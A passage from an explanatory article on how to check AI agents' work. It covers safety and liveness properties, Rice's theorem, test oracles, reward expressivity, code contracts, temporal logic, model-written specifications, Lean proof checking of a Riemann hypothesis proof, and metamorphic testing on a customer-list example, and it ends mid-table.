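where σ is an endless run, σᵢ its first *i* states, α any partial run and β any endless continuation.

"The agent never sends a reminder to a customer who has already paid" is a safety property. One wrong email refutes it, but a year without one doesn't prove that the next email will be right. "Every complaint eventually gets a reply" is a liveness property. Even a complaint that has waited for months doesn't refute it, because a reply could still come. That makes little sense in practice, so the requirement needs a deadline. "Every complaint gets a reply within two days" is a safety property, and a timestamped log can show violations. People preparing requirements for checking should therefore look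 for "eventually", "in the end" and verbs with no deadline. For example, "The customers pay" becomes checkable as "the customers pay within 30 days".

Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a program is fully correct if it never stops with a wrong answer (safety) and eventually stops (liveness). Even if no finite record could confirm a requirement, one might still show that its safety part was violated, so that part is usually worth monitoring.

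If the work is a program, one might hope to avoid the waiting by analysing its code. But Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem in 1953 that limits this too. Take any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it has that property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard short proof, which goes as follows when the property is "removes the duplicates from every list":

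1. Suppose that a perfect checker for this property exists.
2. Take any program A and any input, and ask whether A would ever finish on that input.
3. Write a program B that first runs A on that input, ignores the result, and then correctly removes the duplicates from whatever list B has received.
4. If A finishes, B does its job on every list. If A runs forever, B never gets as far as the list.
5. The checker's verdict on B therefore reveals whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs and inputs, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

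In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of Rice's theorem for tools that analyse and verify programs.

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, including ones as contrived as B, but it doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular program. For example, a program without loops or recursion will finish if each of its steps does, and a tool can confirm from the code that it has neither. A verifier can also reject any program it can't settle and require a simpler one. This means rejecting some correct programs, but it avoids accepting incorrect ones. Or the verifier can require a proof of correctness along with the program, because checking the steps of a proof that someone else has written is routine.

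*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide for an arbitrary model whether its outputs always satisfy a given standard of alignment. Designers could still build models from operations they have already proved to be aligned, and the paper argues that they should. This proposal is for future models and offers little help in checking the output of an existing one.

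Likewise, finite testing can't confirm that a program satisfies a safety property, meaning that it will never misbehave in a given way, but a proof about that program can. The remaining question is how much effort the proof takes.

### Is the check affordable?

Elaine Weyuker's 1982 article *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* called a program non-testable if it has no test oracle, or if working out the right output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. Such programs include those that people write because they don't know the answer, such as a large simulation, and those that produce more output than anyone could go through. Weyuker also warned about testers who think they know the right output but have misunderstood what the program should do.

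Weyuker thought testers could still partly check the programs she called non-testable. They can write a second program independently and compare the results, or try simple inputs with known answers. They can also reject outputs that can't possibly be right. A monthly payroll of $300 for 500 employees, for example, is wrong even if nobody knows the correct figure. Later testers added metamorphic testing, which checks whether the outputs for related inputs are consistent with one another. Weyuker's label is therefore best read as meaning that a full check takes too much work, though a partial one may not.

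Tasks also differ greatly in how much effort checking takes compared with doing the work. Wei's essay on training AI, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives examples across the whole range. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can invent a diet in a minute that would take years to evaluate. Once someone has written an answer key or a good set of tests, each further check takes almost no effort. A business that sends reminders every month therefore has more reason to build a careful check than one that will send them once.

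Wei's *verifier's law* holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Five conditions make a task verifiable in this sense:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- A verifier can check a solution within seconds.
- It can check many solutions at the same time.
- Its verdicts closely track the real quality of the solutions.
- It can rank solutions by quality, not only pass or fail them.

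These are conditions for training, and a requirement can fail several of them and still be checkable. A company can pay a lawyer to spend an afternoon reading one contract before approving it, but that isn't feasible for each of the million attempts a training run has to score. Ranking also matters much less to someone who only wants to know whether to accept the work. Agreement and accuracy matter both for training and for accepting work.

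As evidence, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also says it would be hard for a benchmark to become popular without meeting the first four conditions. Popular benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are hard to verify, so they can't show how much slower progress on those tasks would be.

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* raises a sharper objection. The post traces the common belief that checking is easier than doing to NP, a class of problems defined roughly by having solutions that are easy to check. Because of that definition, these problems can't show that checking is easier in general. For example, it is easy to write a program that finishes, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it finishes.

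One commenter replies that this hardly matters to someone who delegates work. If I ask for a pile of sand more than six inches high and get one that is barely over six, I can ask for a taller pile without measuring to a millionth of an inch. Likewise, a client can return any program that doesn't obviously finish. The post's defender answers that this approach fails when a requirement covers all inputs, and against an adversary, who will look for work that seems obviously fine but isn't. On this view, writing secure software is easier than verifying that somebody else's software is secure.

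The commenter accepts the point about arbitrary software but notes that a *specific* claim of a security flaw is usually easy to confirm, since whoever found the flaw can demonstrate an attack. Another participant objects that confirming reported flaws never establishes that none remain. Both are right, but about different criteria. Acceptance usually requires that no flaw exists, which is much harder to check than whether a particular flaw exists.

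A result can be much easier to check if the worker supplies evidence with it. Another comment gives the example of a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Making one takes a single multiplication, but confirming that someone else's large number has this form takes far more work because the checker has to factor it. If the maker also supplies the two primes, the checker only has to multiply them and test that each is prime. Similarly, an agent that merges customer records can list each merge with its reason, so that a reviewer can check forty merges instead of searching 4,000 records for mistakes. The list doesn't reveal duplicates that the agent missed, however.

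As a rough estimate, a check is worth up to *p* × *d* × *h* per piece of work, less the cost of its false rejections, where *p* is the share of work that is bad, *d* is the share of bad work the check catches, and *h* is the cost of each undetected mistake. If 5% of the work is bad, the check catches 80% of the bad work, and each undetected mistake costs $500, the check is worth at most $20 per piece. That would cover a program or a quick look by a person, but not an hour of an accountant's time.

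### Can it be expressed as a reward?

A verifier for finished work only has to accept or reject it correctly. If the verifier is also used to train an agent, its rewards must make the behaviour people want score highest. The usual kind of reward cannot do this for some clear and checkable requirements.

That kind is the *Markov reward*, a number that depends only on the current situation, the action taken there and perhaps the situation that follows. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such rewards can express. They described tasks as a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, or a ranking of the sequences of events that behaviours produce. For each type of description, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

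The paper's most instructive example has two situations and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each situation. For instance, an agent might write to two customers in turn, using wording A or wording B, and its owner might want the customers to get different wordings. A program could check this by comparing the two messages. But scoring each message separately can fail. With invented rewards of 4 for A and 6 for B with customer 1, and 5 for A and 7 for B with customer 2, B scores higher both times, so an agent that maximizes reward would send both customers the same wording.

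| Customer 1 | Customer 2 | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Yes | 4 + 7 = 11 |
| B | A | Yes | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| A | A | No | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| B | B | No | 6 + 7 = 13 |

An agent trained on these rewards will send B to both. Changing the numbers doesn't help, because the two acceptable rows together contain each of the four rewards exactly once, and so do the two unacceptable rows. Both pairs therefore have the same sum (22 here), so the acceptable choices can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. The same argument holds if later rewards are given less weight, as is common in training, although the figures change.

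Abel and colleagues give an equally simple task, in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, no matter which. They also tested random sets of acceptable behaviours in small artificial environments, and in nearly all settings some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets without one grew as the acceptable behaviours became more different from each other. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out when such rewards can express three other kinds of task: those with several objectives, those where risk matters as well as the average result, and those that concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

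Letting the reward depend on more information often solves the problem. If the situation includes which wording customer 1 received, the reward for customer 2's message can favour the other wording. Abel and colleagues excluded rewards that depend on the full history, partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast that learning becomes difficult. They also found an efficient algorithm that determines whether a Markov reward exists for a task and constructs one if it does. But the algorithm needs a complete description of a finite environment, which people seldom have outside games and simulations.

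When a language model is trained on verifiable rewards, this limit mostly doesn't apply within a single response, because the verifier reads the whole response before scoring it. The limit does apply when a requirement concerns several pieces of work together, such as variety across a hundred messages or a fair division of discounts among customers. To check these requirements, the verifier has to score the whole batch instead of each message alone.

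### Where each kind of requirement goes

Many requirements need more than one row of the table below because only part of each is exact. For instance, a program can reject a reminder that contains a threat, while a rubric covers the rest of its tone. A reward model needs many recorded choices, so a business that sends a few dozen reminders a month will do better to have a person review them.

| Kind of requirement | Example | Where to send it |
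|---|---|---|
| Settled answer, with complete evidence that is cheap to inspect | No email address is on the list twice | Executable check |
| Settled answer, but a definition or fact is missing | Every customer with an "overdue" invoice got a reminder | Ask or look it up, then executable check |
| Action that leaves no trace | The agent opened no private messages | Executable check if a log was running; otherwise human decision on whether to accept the risk |
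| Outcome that comes later | The customers pay | Partial check now; executable check at a fixed deadline |
| Correct behaviour on every future input | The program never merges two different people | Partial check by testing; proof where a mistake would cost enough |
| Right answer unknown or too expensive to work out | Next year's sales forecast is sound | Partial check |
| Quality that people can describe | The reminder is friendly | Rubric |
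| Quality that people recognise but can't describe | The text sounds like our company | Reward model if there are many recorded choices; otherwise human decision |
| Private feeling | The customers do not feel pressed | Rubric for the wording, as a partial check; ask a few customers |
| Matter on which informed people still disagree | Whether to remind a customer who has just been bereaved | Human decision |

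## Writing exact checks: tests, state checks and formal specifications

When a requirement has a settled answer and leaves evidence that a program can read, someone has to decide how strict the check should be. Lahiri orders the options from tests to code contracts, logical contracts and finally domain-specific languages. Later options rule out more wrong programs but usually take more work to write and more training to read.

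### From one example to every input

A *test* gives one input and the output it should produce. In the ambiguous request to remove duplicates from a list, someone may want the repeated numbers gone altogether. A test for that reading might be:

```
remove_duplicates([1, 2, 3, 2, 4]) == [1, 3, 4]
```

Almost anyone can read this test, and writing it takes a minute. The program that a language model typically writes keeps one copy of the 2, so it fails the test. But passing the test guarantees the right behaviour for this list only, so a program that returned 1, 3, 4 whatever its input would also pass. Adding tests rules out more wrong programs, but not all of them.

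A *code contract* is a rule that must hold for whatever input the program receives. It may be a precondition (true before the program runs), a postcondition (true afterwards) or an invariant (true throughout). Lahiri gives a postcondition for the same reading of the request. In Python, with some of the names changed, it is:

```
assert all(original.count(n) == 1 for n in result)
assert all(n in result for n in original if original.count(n) == 1)
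```

The first line requires every number in the result to have occurred exactly once in the original list. The second requires every number that occurred exactly once to be in the result. If the original list is 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the output 1, 2, 3, 4 fails because 2 occurred twice, and the output 1, 3 fails because 4 is missing.

The postcondition still has gaps. The output 4, 3, 1 passes because neither line mentions order. So does 1, 1, 3, 4, because neither line limits how often a number may appear in the result. One stricter line closes both gaps:

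```
assert result == [n for n in original if original.count(n) == 1]
```

But this line contains a program that does the whole task, so a complete postcondition for a task this simple amounts to a second solution. Contracts save more effort when a correct result is easier to describe than to compute. For example, a sorting program must return the same items, each no smaller than the one before, and that rule is much shorter than a fast sorting program.

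Programmers can leave contracts on while the software is in use, so that the contracts check every real input, including ones no tester thought of. But a contract reports a violation only when one happens, and checking it takes computing time. Lahiri's opening line searches the whole original list for each number in the result, which takes up to 16 million comparisons for a list of 4,000 and up to a trillion for a list of a million. A computer can do the first in a moment, but not the second. Reading a contract also takes some knowledge of programming.

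A *logical contract* covers all possible inputs before the program runs. Lahiri's two lines become one formula:

$$\forall n:\ n \in \text{result} \iff \text{count}(n, \text{original}) = 1$$

A program verifier then tries to prove that the code satisfies the specification. Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a tool for Rust programs, both work this way. They translate the problem into logical formulas and pass these to a solver, which can decide many of them automatically. Loops cause the most trouble because they may repeat any number of times, so someone has to supply a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after each repetition.

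*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that reverses the digits of a number. It moves digits one at a time from the end of the old number to the end of the new one, so 123 and 0 become 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, then 0 and 321. The invariant is that finishing the reversal from the current pair gives the right answer. This is true at the start, and each step preserves it, so when the old number has no digits left, the new number must be the answer.

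A proof like this guarantees more than any number of tests, but it covers only the property stated in the formula. Few people outside the field can read the formula, and writing the proof used to take an expert.

A *domain-specific language* is a notation for one narrow kind of program. Specifications written in it are complete enough for a compiler to generate the program from them, so nobody has to compare the code with the specification afterwards. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, in which language models turn the written standards for network messages into specifications in a language called 3D. A verified compiler then produces the programs that read those messages, and the system has done this for 20 standard formats. Someone first has to design the language and prove its compiler correct, which is worthwhile only for kinds of programs that people need repeatedly. Any mistake in the specification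 also ends up in the generated program.

A small language can be readable for people who don't program. Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, designed one for people who have a model build their web applications and never look at the code. The user clicks on parts of the application to state what should lead to what, and the system records a rule such as

$$P(w(\text{cartCount}) \mid A(\text{addCharger})) = 1$$

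This means clicking the "add charger" button must always update the number of items shown in the cart. A 0 instead of the 1 would mean the click must never update that number. A program then searches the code for any path that breaks the rule.

The team planted 30 violations in four applications. FlowCheck found all 30 with no false alarms, while the best of three language models found 26. But the planted violations were all of rules written in FlowCheck's own language, so the test left out every fault that the language can't express. The team also collected 23 faults that arose while models were building applications, and these are a better guide to FlowCheck's coverage. Its language could fully express 11 of them.

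### Checks on text

Some properties of a text are exact, such as its length or whether it mentions a date. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, tests for them. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) describes it as having 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, including word limits and required keywords.

Models soon became good at those particular types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 new constraints, including counting, copying and rearranging words or characters. Most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints and had trouble with unfamiliar ones. A high score on a fixed list of checks is therefore weak evidence that a model follows exact instructions in general.

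IFBench's developers acknowledge that it is limited because many of the constraints people give in practice have no easily verifiable answer, and the ones that do can seem contrived. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) presents a later benchmark that combines exact constraints with requirements about tone and topic. Its developers chose tone and topic as the least subjective requirements, and left out clarity and fluency because people judge them too differently.

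Even a word limit needs a definition. Programs differ in whether they count "follow-up" as one word or two, and whether they include the address at the top of a letter. These small differences cause false rejections when a text is close to the limit. False acceptances are more likely when the property being checked is only a proxy for what the person wanted. For example, a limit of 15 words per sentence is easy to check, but a text can meet it and still be impossible to follow.

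### Checks on the final state

Most agents change files, records or settings on a computer. A state check inspects the final state and ignores the steps the agent took to reach it. *UI-Mate* requires a verifier to fail the starting state and pass a finished reference state. This condition has to apply to the verifier as a whole, not to each check in it, because prohibitions such as "don't email the wrong person" are already satisfied at the start. A verifier made only of prohibitions would therefore pass an agent that did nothing.

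UI-Mate also divides the work of writing these checks between two agents. One builds the task with its starting and finished states, and the other writes the verifier from the task description, without being guided by how the reference was produced. If a single agent did both, it could build the same misunderstanding into the reference and the verifier, and the two would agree even though both were wrong. UI-Mate warns that separate agents can also share a blind spot.

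The owner's rule about reminders suits a state check well, because customers, invoices and sent messages are all records. The rule is that every customer with an overdue invoice receives exactly one reminder and nobody else receives any. If *C* is the set of customers and *M* the set of reminders sent in this round, then in logic it reads:

$$\forall c \in C:\ \text{overdue}(c) \Rightarrow |\{m \in M : \text{to}(m) = c\}| = 1$$

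$$\forall m \in M:\ \text{to}(m) \in C \,\wedge\, \text{overdue}(\text{to}(m))$$

The upper formula requires the number of reminders sent to each customer with an overdue invoice to be one. The lower formula requires every reminder to have gone to such a customer. If it instead required that customers without overdue invoices received no reminders, it would allow a reminder to someone who isn't a customer, for instance because the agent mistyped an address.

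A database query for the rule works best when it lists the violations. The work passes if the list is empty. If it isn't, the owner can see who was affected.

```sql
WITH overdue AS (
  SELECT DISTINCT customer_id FROM invoices
  WHERE due_date < :today
    AND (paid_at IS NULL OR paid_at > :sending_began)
),
sent AS (
  SELECT customer_id, COUNT(*) AS n FROM reminders
  WHERE sent_at >= :sending_began
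  GROUP BY customer_id
)
SELECT o.customer_id, 'should have exactly one' AS problem
FROM overdue o LEFT JOIN sent s ON s.customer_id = o.customer_id
WHERE COALESCE(s.n, 0) <> 1
UNION ALL
SELECT s.customer_id, 'should have none'
FROM sent s LEFT JOIN overdue o ON o.customer_id = s.customer_id
WHERE o.customer_id IS NULL;
```

The top half makes two temporary tables, one listing the customers who owed money when the sending began and one counting the reminders each customer received. The bottom half checks each table against the other. The time of sending matters because a customer who pays an hour after getting the reminder should still have received it.

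Before the agent starts, the query lists every overdue customer, so it correctly fails. In a month when no customer is overdue, it correctly passes without the agent doing anything. The query also relies on duplicate customer records having been removed. If Anna Berg is still listed under two customer numbers, with an overdue invoice under each, she can receive two reminders and the query will still pass, because it identifies customers by number. The owner probably can't read the query, but should check its definition of "overdue", which currently includes invoices that the customer has partly paid or is disputing.

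### Rules about behaviour over time

A state check can't confirm that an agent made a backup *before* deleting anything. For rules about order, the verifier needs a record of the whole run and a notation for describing it. The standard notation is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which treats a run as a sequence of moments and lists which basic statements are true at each one. Its main symbols are:

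- □*p*: *p* is true at every moment.
- ◇*p*: *p* is true at some moment.
- ○*p*: *p* is true at the next moment.
- *p* U *q*: *q* becomes true at some moment, and *p* is true at every moment until then.

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) uses a delivery robot as its example. The rule that the robot must visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2 is written in temporal logic as ◇street5 ∧ □¬lot2. Rules can also be nested. For example, the rule that whenever the robot is at street 5, it must stay out of parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4 is written as □(street5 → (¬lot2 U house4)).

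This nested formula also requires the robot to reach house 4 at some point after each visit to street 5. The English word "until" is less definite. Someone who says "don't touch the wiring until the electrician comes" isn't promising that the electrician will come. LTL has a separate symbol, W, for this weaker meaning, and a translator has to choose between the two meanings.

Few people write such formulas from scratch. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett collected specifications from many projects and found that most of them followed a small number of patterns. A writer can choose a pattern and fill in the events:

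| Pattern | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | The agent never opens private messages | □¬open |
| Existence | The agent makes a report at some point | ◇report |
| Response | Every complaint gets a reply | □(complaint → ◇reply) |
| Precedence | The agent deletes nothing before making a backup | ¬delete W backup |

The response pattern needs a deadline before any log can violate it, and plain LTL has no clock to express one.

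Patterns seem to cover most of what people ask of simple robots. In one set of 678 instructions, Schön and colleagues could express all but four of the intended formulas with eight patterns, though they chose the patterns after looking at the formulas. Their translator, a small classifier, answers fixed questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which place, and assembles the formula from the answers. It can't produce an invalid formula, and it runs on a computer the size of a credit card. A person who can't write LTL could answer the same questions.

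### How well models write specifications

A formula can be well formed and still mean the wrong thing. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a specialised translation system whose formulas were well formed 93.7% of the time but had the intended meaning only 27.8% of the time. The general-purpose models it was compared with were about two years old and did worse.

Current models do much better, at least on other benchmarks. Schön and colleagues counted a translation as right only if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula:

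| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Robot errands with numbered places and objects | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Nested rules about five colours | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Commands to a rover in a mine | 97.2% | 96.2% |

Nesting is the main difficulty. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that success fell as the formula became more complex, while the length of the English sentence mattered less consistently, so even a short sentence can be hard to translate. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), six models translated 15 requirements. On nine, the average success rate at the first attempt was 83% or higher. On the hardest, it was 17%, and only two of the six models produced a correct translation in any of five attempts.

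Specifications of ordinary programs are harder to get right, because real software has more unstated rules than a robot's task. Defects4J is a commonly used collection of real bugs from large Java projects. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of these bugs, including some that an established tool for inferring such conditions had missed.

*Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) has a model build the specification from the top down. The model writes the outermost condition first, leaves its parts as descriptions in English, and then defines them one by one. After each step, a solver checks the unfinished specification against a few examples. In one problem, the task is to decide whether a single bomb, which clears its own row and column, can destroy every wall on a grid. One example places the bomb in cell (1, 1) of a grid with only one cell. If the model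 has numbered the cells from 0, the solver finds the contradiction before the model defines what the bomb does.

This produced correct specifications for 59 of 127 difficult programming problems, against 24 for the better of two earlier methods. One earlier method tended to produce specifications that checked almost nothing. For a problem about whether two squares intersect, it required only that the answer be "YES" or "NO". The standard for "correct" was lenient, however, because a specification only had to accept all the right outputs and reject more than half of a set of wrong ones. Lee and Heo made the wrong outputs by shuffling right outputs among the inputs, and realistic mistakes are often closer to the right answer than these.

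Defects4J was a harder test. For 501 methods (units of a Java program) involved in known bugs, Expecto wrote 42 specifications that caught the bug and accepted all the correct behaviour. The earlier approaches produced 6 and 14. Another 401 of Expecto's specifications accepted the correct behaviour but missed the bug, so an owner who relied on Expecto would have had few false alarms but very little protection against bugs.

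The newest benchmarks measure specifications, code and proofs separately. *VeriContest* (2026) has about a thousand programming competition problems with expert-reviewed specifications. GPT-5.5, which scored highest when the benchmark appeared in May, wrote correct code for 92% of the problems and a correct specification for 48% at the first attempt. When given both the specification and the code, it proved that the code met the specification for 14%. It did all three from the problem description alone for 5%. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) cites scores on this combined task for the benchmark's LeetCode problems of 5.5% for GPT-5.5 and 1.9% for Claude Opus 4.7.

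Proof was the bottleneck for about five months. In October, Serbanuta and colleagues translated the specifications and programs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and had Claude Opus 5.5 write the proofs. It proved all 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 problems in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The conditions were easier than in May, since each agent could submit a proof up to 40 times and revise it after errors, but 71% of the proofs passed at the first official check. With the benchmark's original tool, Opus 5.5 also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, so the switch to Lean doesn't explain the improvement either.

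A proof would mean little if translation had weakened the specification, so the team also checked its translations. It validated 658 of them with the benchmark's test cases. Agents reviewed the others, some only by sampling, and found no errors. The experiment shows that a good specification of a small program now takes little effort to enforce. It doesn't show how to get one, because the original specifications came from the benchmark.

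Recent evidence on that question is less encouraging. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 400 problems in four programming languages, in which models write their own specifications, and found that the quality of those specifications still limits overall success. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) used model-written specifications to judge whether C programs met their requirements. This method rejected many correct programs because the specifications were invalid, impossible to verify or unfaithful to the requirement. Even when invalid specifications were excluded, the verdicts correlated negatively with whether the programs were correct.

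Newer models probably do better than May's 48% at writing specifications. Another option is to reuse rules that people have already written. In a property-based test, an engineer states a general rule and a program tries it on many generated inputs. *FVSpec* (2026) turns these tests into Lean theorems, which state the rule for every input. The rule still comes from someone who knew what the software was for.

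### What a proof checker leaves for people to read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in a day, but the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day.

They could do so because the statement is short. As Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* shows, Mathlib's version takes one line, which in ordinary notation is:

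$$\forall s \in \mathbb{C}:\ \zeta(s) = 0 \,\wedge\, \neg\exists n \in \mathbb{N}: s = -2(n+1) \,\wedge\, s \neq 1 \ \Rightarrow\ \text{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In words, every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, except the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

The certification followed four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), an article on a mathematicians' blog about Lean. As the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out, the answers were:

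1. The formal statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
4. The proof is valid. Several independent checkers accepted it, including two that come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one.

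Computers did nearly all the work on the last three. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker went through the entire proof in under half an hour.

People have to check the statement by reading both the line above and the definitions it relies on, because a wrong definition of the zeta function would give a theorem about something else. Mathlib has good evidence that its definition is correct. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes adding the definition together with proofs of well-known facts about the function, such as that its value at 2 is π²/6. A wrong definition would be unlikely to satisfy them all.

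A formal statement can look right and be wrong. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's last theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it because it is well formed.

The code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies, so "checked in Lean" may not cover the paper's main result. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which about 290 came with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for around 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

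Checking a formal statement can also mean reading far more than one line. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that aren't in Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most irregular groups on that list, and considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is some evidence, because a garbled statement is often false, like the one about Fermat, and then has no proof. But a garbled statement can also be true, and then the checker will accept its proof.

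## Checks for when the right answer is unknown

Someone has to know the correct output to write an exact check, and often nobody does when an agent merges near-identical customer records. A list of 4,000 customers may contain an "Anna Berg", an "A. Berg" and an "Anna Bergh". The only sure way to tell which records belong to the same person is to go through the whole list by hand, which is the job the owner wanted to delegate. Testers call this the *oracle problem*, and it affects all the programs that Weyuker called non-testable.

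Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the verdict comes from:

- A *specified* oracle (317 publications) is a formal statement of correct behaviour, such as a postcondition.
- A *derived* oracle (245) draws on something that already exists, such as another program, an earlier version, the documentation or other runs of the same program.
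- An *implicit* oracle (76) detects what would be wrong in almost any program, such as a crash.
- The *human* oracle is the person who judges the output when nothing else can. Research on this case (56) mostly tries to give that person less to do.

Implicit oracles require no knowledge of the task. A tester can feed a program random input for days, a method called *fuzzing*, and wait for it to crash. But a deduplication program can delete half the customers without crashing. Human oracles do better when test cases are few, short and realistic. In one experiment the survey cites, people judged generated text faster and more accurately when it resembled real words. Similarly, the owner will notice a wrong merge of Anna and Erik Berg sooner than one of "xq7 Lw" and "xq7 Lv".

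For the customer list, derived oracles are the most useful.

### Comparing with another program

In one of the oldest derived methods, another team writes a second program, called a *pseudo-oracle*, from the same requirements, perhaps in a different programming language. The tester runs both programs on the same inputs and examines every input for which the outputs differ. If two deduplication programs give different results for 30 of 4,000 customer records, the owner has to look at only those 30. With three or more programs, the tester can accept an output that enough of them produce.

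Comparing programs written by separate teams misses any input on which the programs make the same mistake. Suppose two programs each get about 2% of 4,000 records wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about 0.04% of the records, which is one or two. But if half of each program's errors come from a shared misunderstanding, both will be wrong about at least 1%, or 40 records, and the comparison won't flag those 40. Shared misunderstandings are likely because both teams read the same vague instruction and find the same cases difficult. For example, if both teams assume that one email address means one customer, both programs will merge the records of a married couple who share a mailbox.

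Mughal and Bilal therefore grade references by how independent they are. A separately developed program is the strongest, a comparison among existing programs is weaker, and agreement among several programs written by the same language model is the weakest. Some recent systems nevertheless use model-written programs and treat the output they agree on as the expected answer. This takes little effort, but a misreading typical of the model can appear in every program it writes.

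### Comparing with an earlier version

*Regression testing* uses the outputs of a program's old version as the reference. The tester saves these outputs for a set of inputs, runs the new version on the same inputs and investigates each difference.

Whether a difference between the old and new versions is an error depends on why someone changed the program. After a repair, the old expectations should still hold for everything that already worked. A new feature adds expectations, and a change in the requirements replaces the old expectations that conflict with it. For example, if the owner decides that a shared phone number no longer makes two records duplicates, the new version should treat records with shared phone numbers differently, but any other difference is suspicious.

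Regression testing compares a program's new version with its old one, so it can reveal what a change broke but not mistakes the old version already made. Tools that infer rules from past runs have the same weakness. One such tool, Daikon, runs a program on many inputs and keeps the candidate rules that no run violated, such as "the output is never longer than the input". Some of these rules hold only by accident, so a person has to sort the correct rules from the incorrect ones. In a study that Barr and colleagues cite, people misclassified half of the incorrect rules that Daikon had inferred for a set of Java programs.

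### Comparing a program with itself

*Metamorphic testing* needs neither a second program nor an old version. It relies on people often knowing how two outputs should be related even when they know neither. Few people could say what *e* to the power of 0.3 is, but multiplying it by *e* to the power of −0.3 must give 1. The procedure is:

1. Run the program on an input and keep the output without judging it.
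2. Change the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, or no effect.
3. Run the program on the changed input.
4. Compare the two outputs. If the expected relation doesn't hold, at least one of them is wrong, or the relation is.

The relations don't have to be numerical. Testers have applied the method to search engines, where nobody can list the right results for a query. If one query should return the combined results of two others, it must return at least as many pages as either of them.

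Two relations suit the customer list. Shuffling the rows must not change which customers remain, and neither must adding an exact copy of a row. If *D(L)* stands for the customers left after deduplicating list *L*, regardless of their order, then

$$D(\text{shuffle}(L)) = D(L) \qquad\qquad D(L + r) = D(L)\ \text{ for any row } r \text{ already in } L$$

The program also needs a fixed rule for which duplicate to keep, and here it keeps the record with the lowest customer number. If it kept whichever came first, shuffling the records could leave "A. Berg" in place of "Anna Berg", and the check would raise a false alarm.

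Suppose the list has four rows: 101 Anna Berg, 102 A. Berg, 103 Carl Dahl and 104 Erik Berg. Records 101 and 102 are the same person. Erik is Anna's husband, and all three Berg records have the same email address. The right answer is 101, 103 and 104, but the tester doesn't know that. The table shows which customers remain after each of three faulty programs runs.

| Fault in the program | Original list | Shuffled to 101, 103, 102, 104 | Copy of 103 added below it | Result |
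|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares each record only with the one above it | 101, 103, 104 | 101, 102, 103, 104 | 101, 103, 104 | Caught by shuffling |
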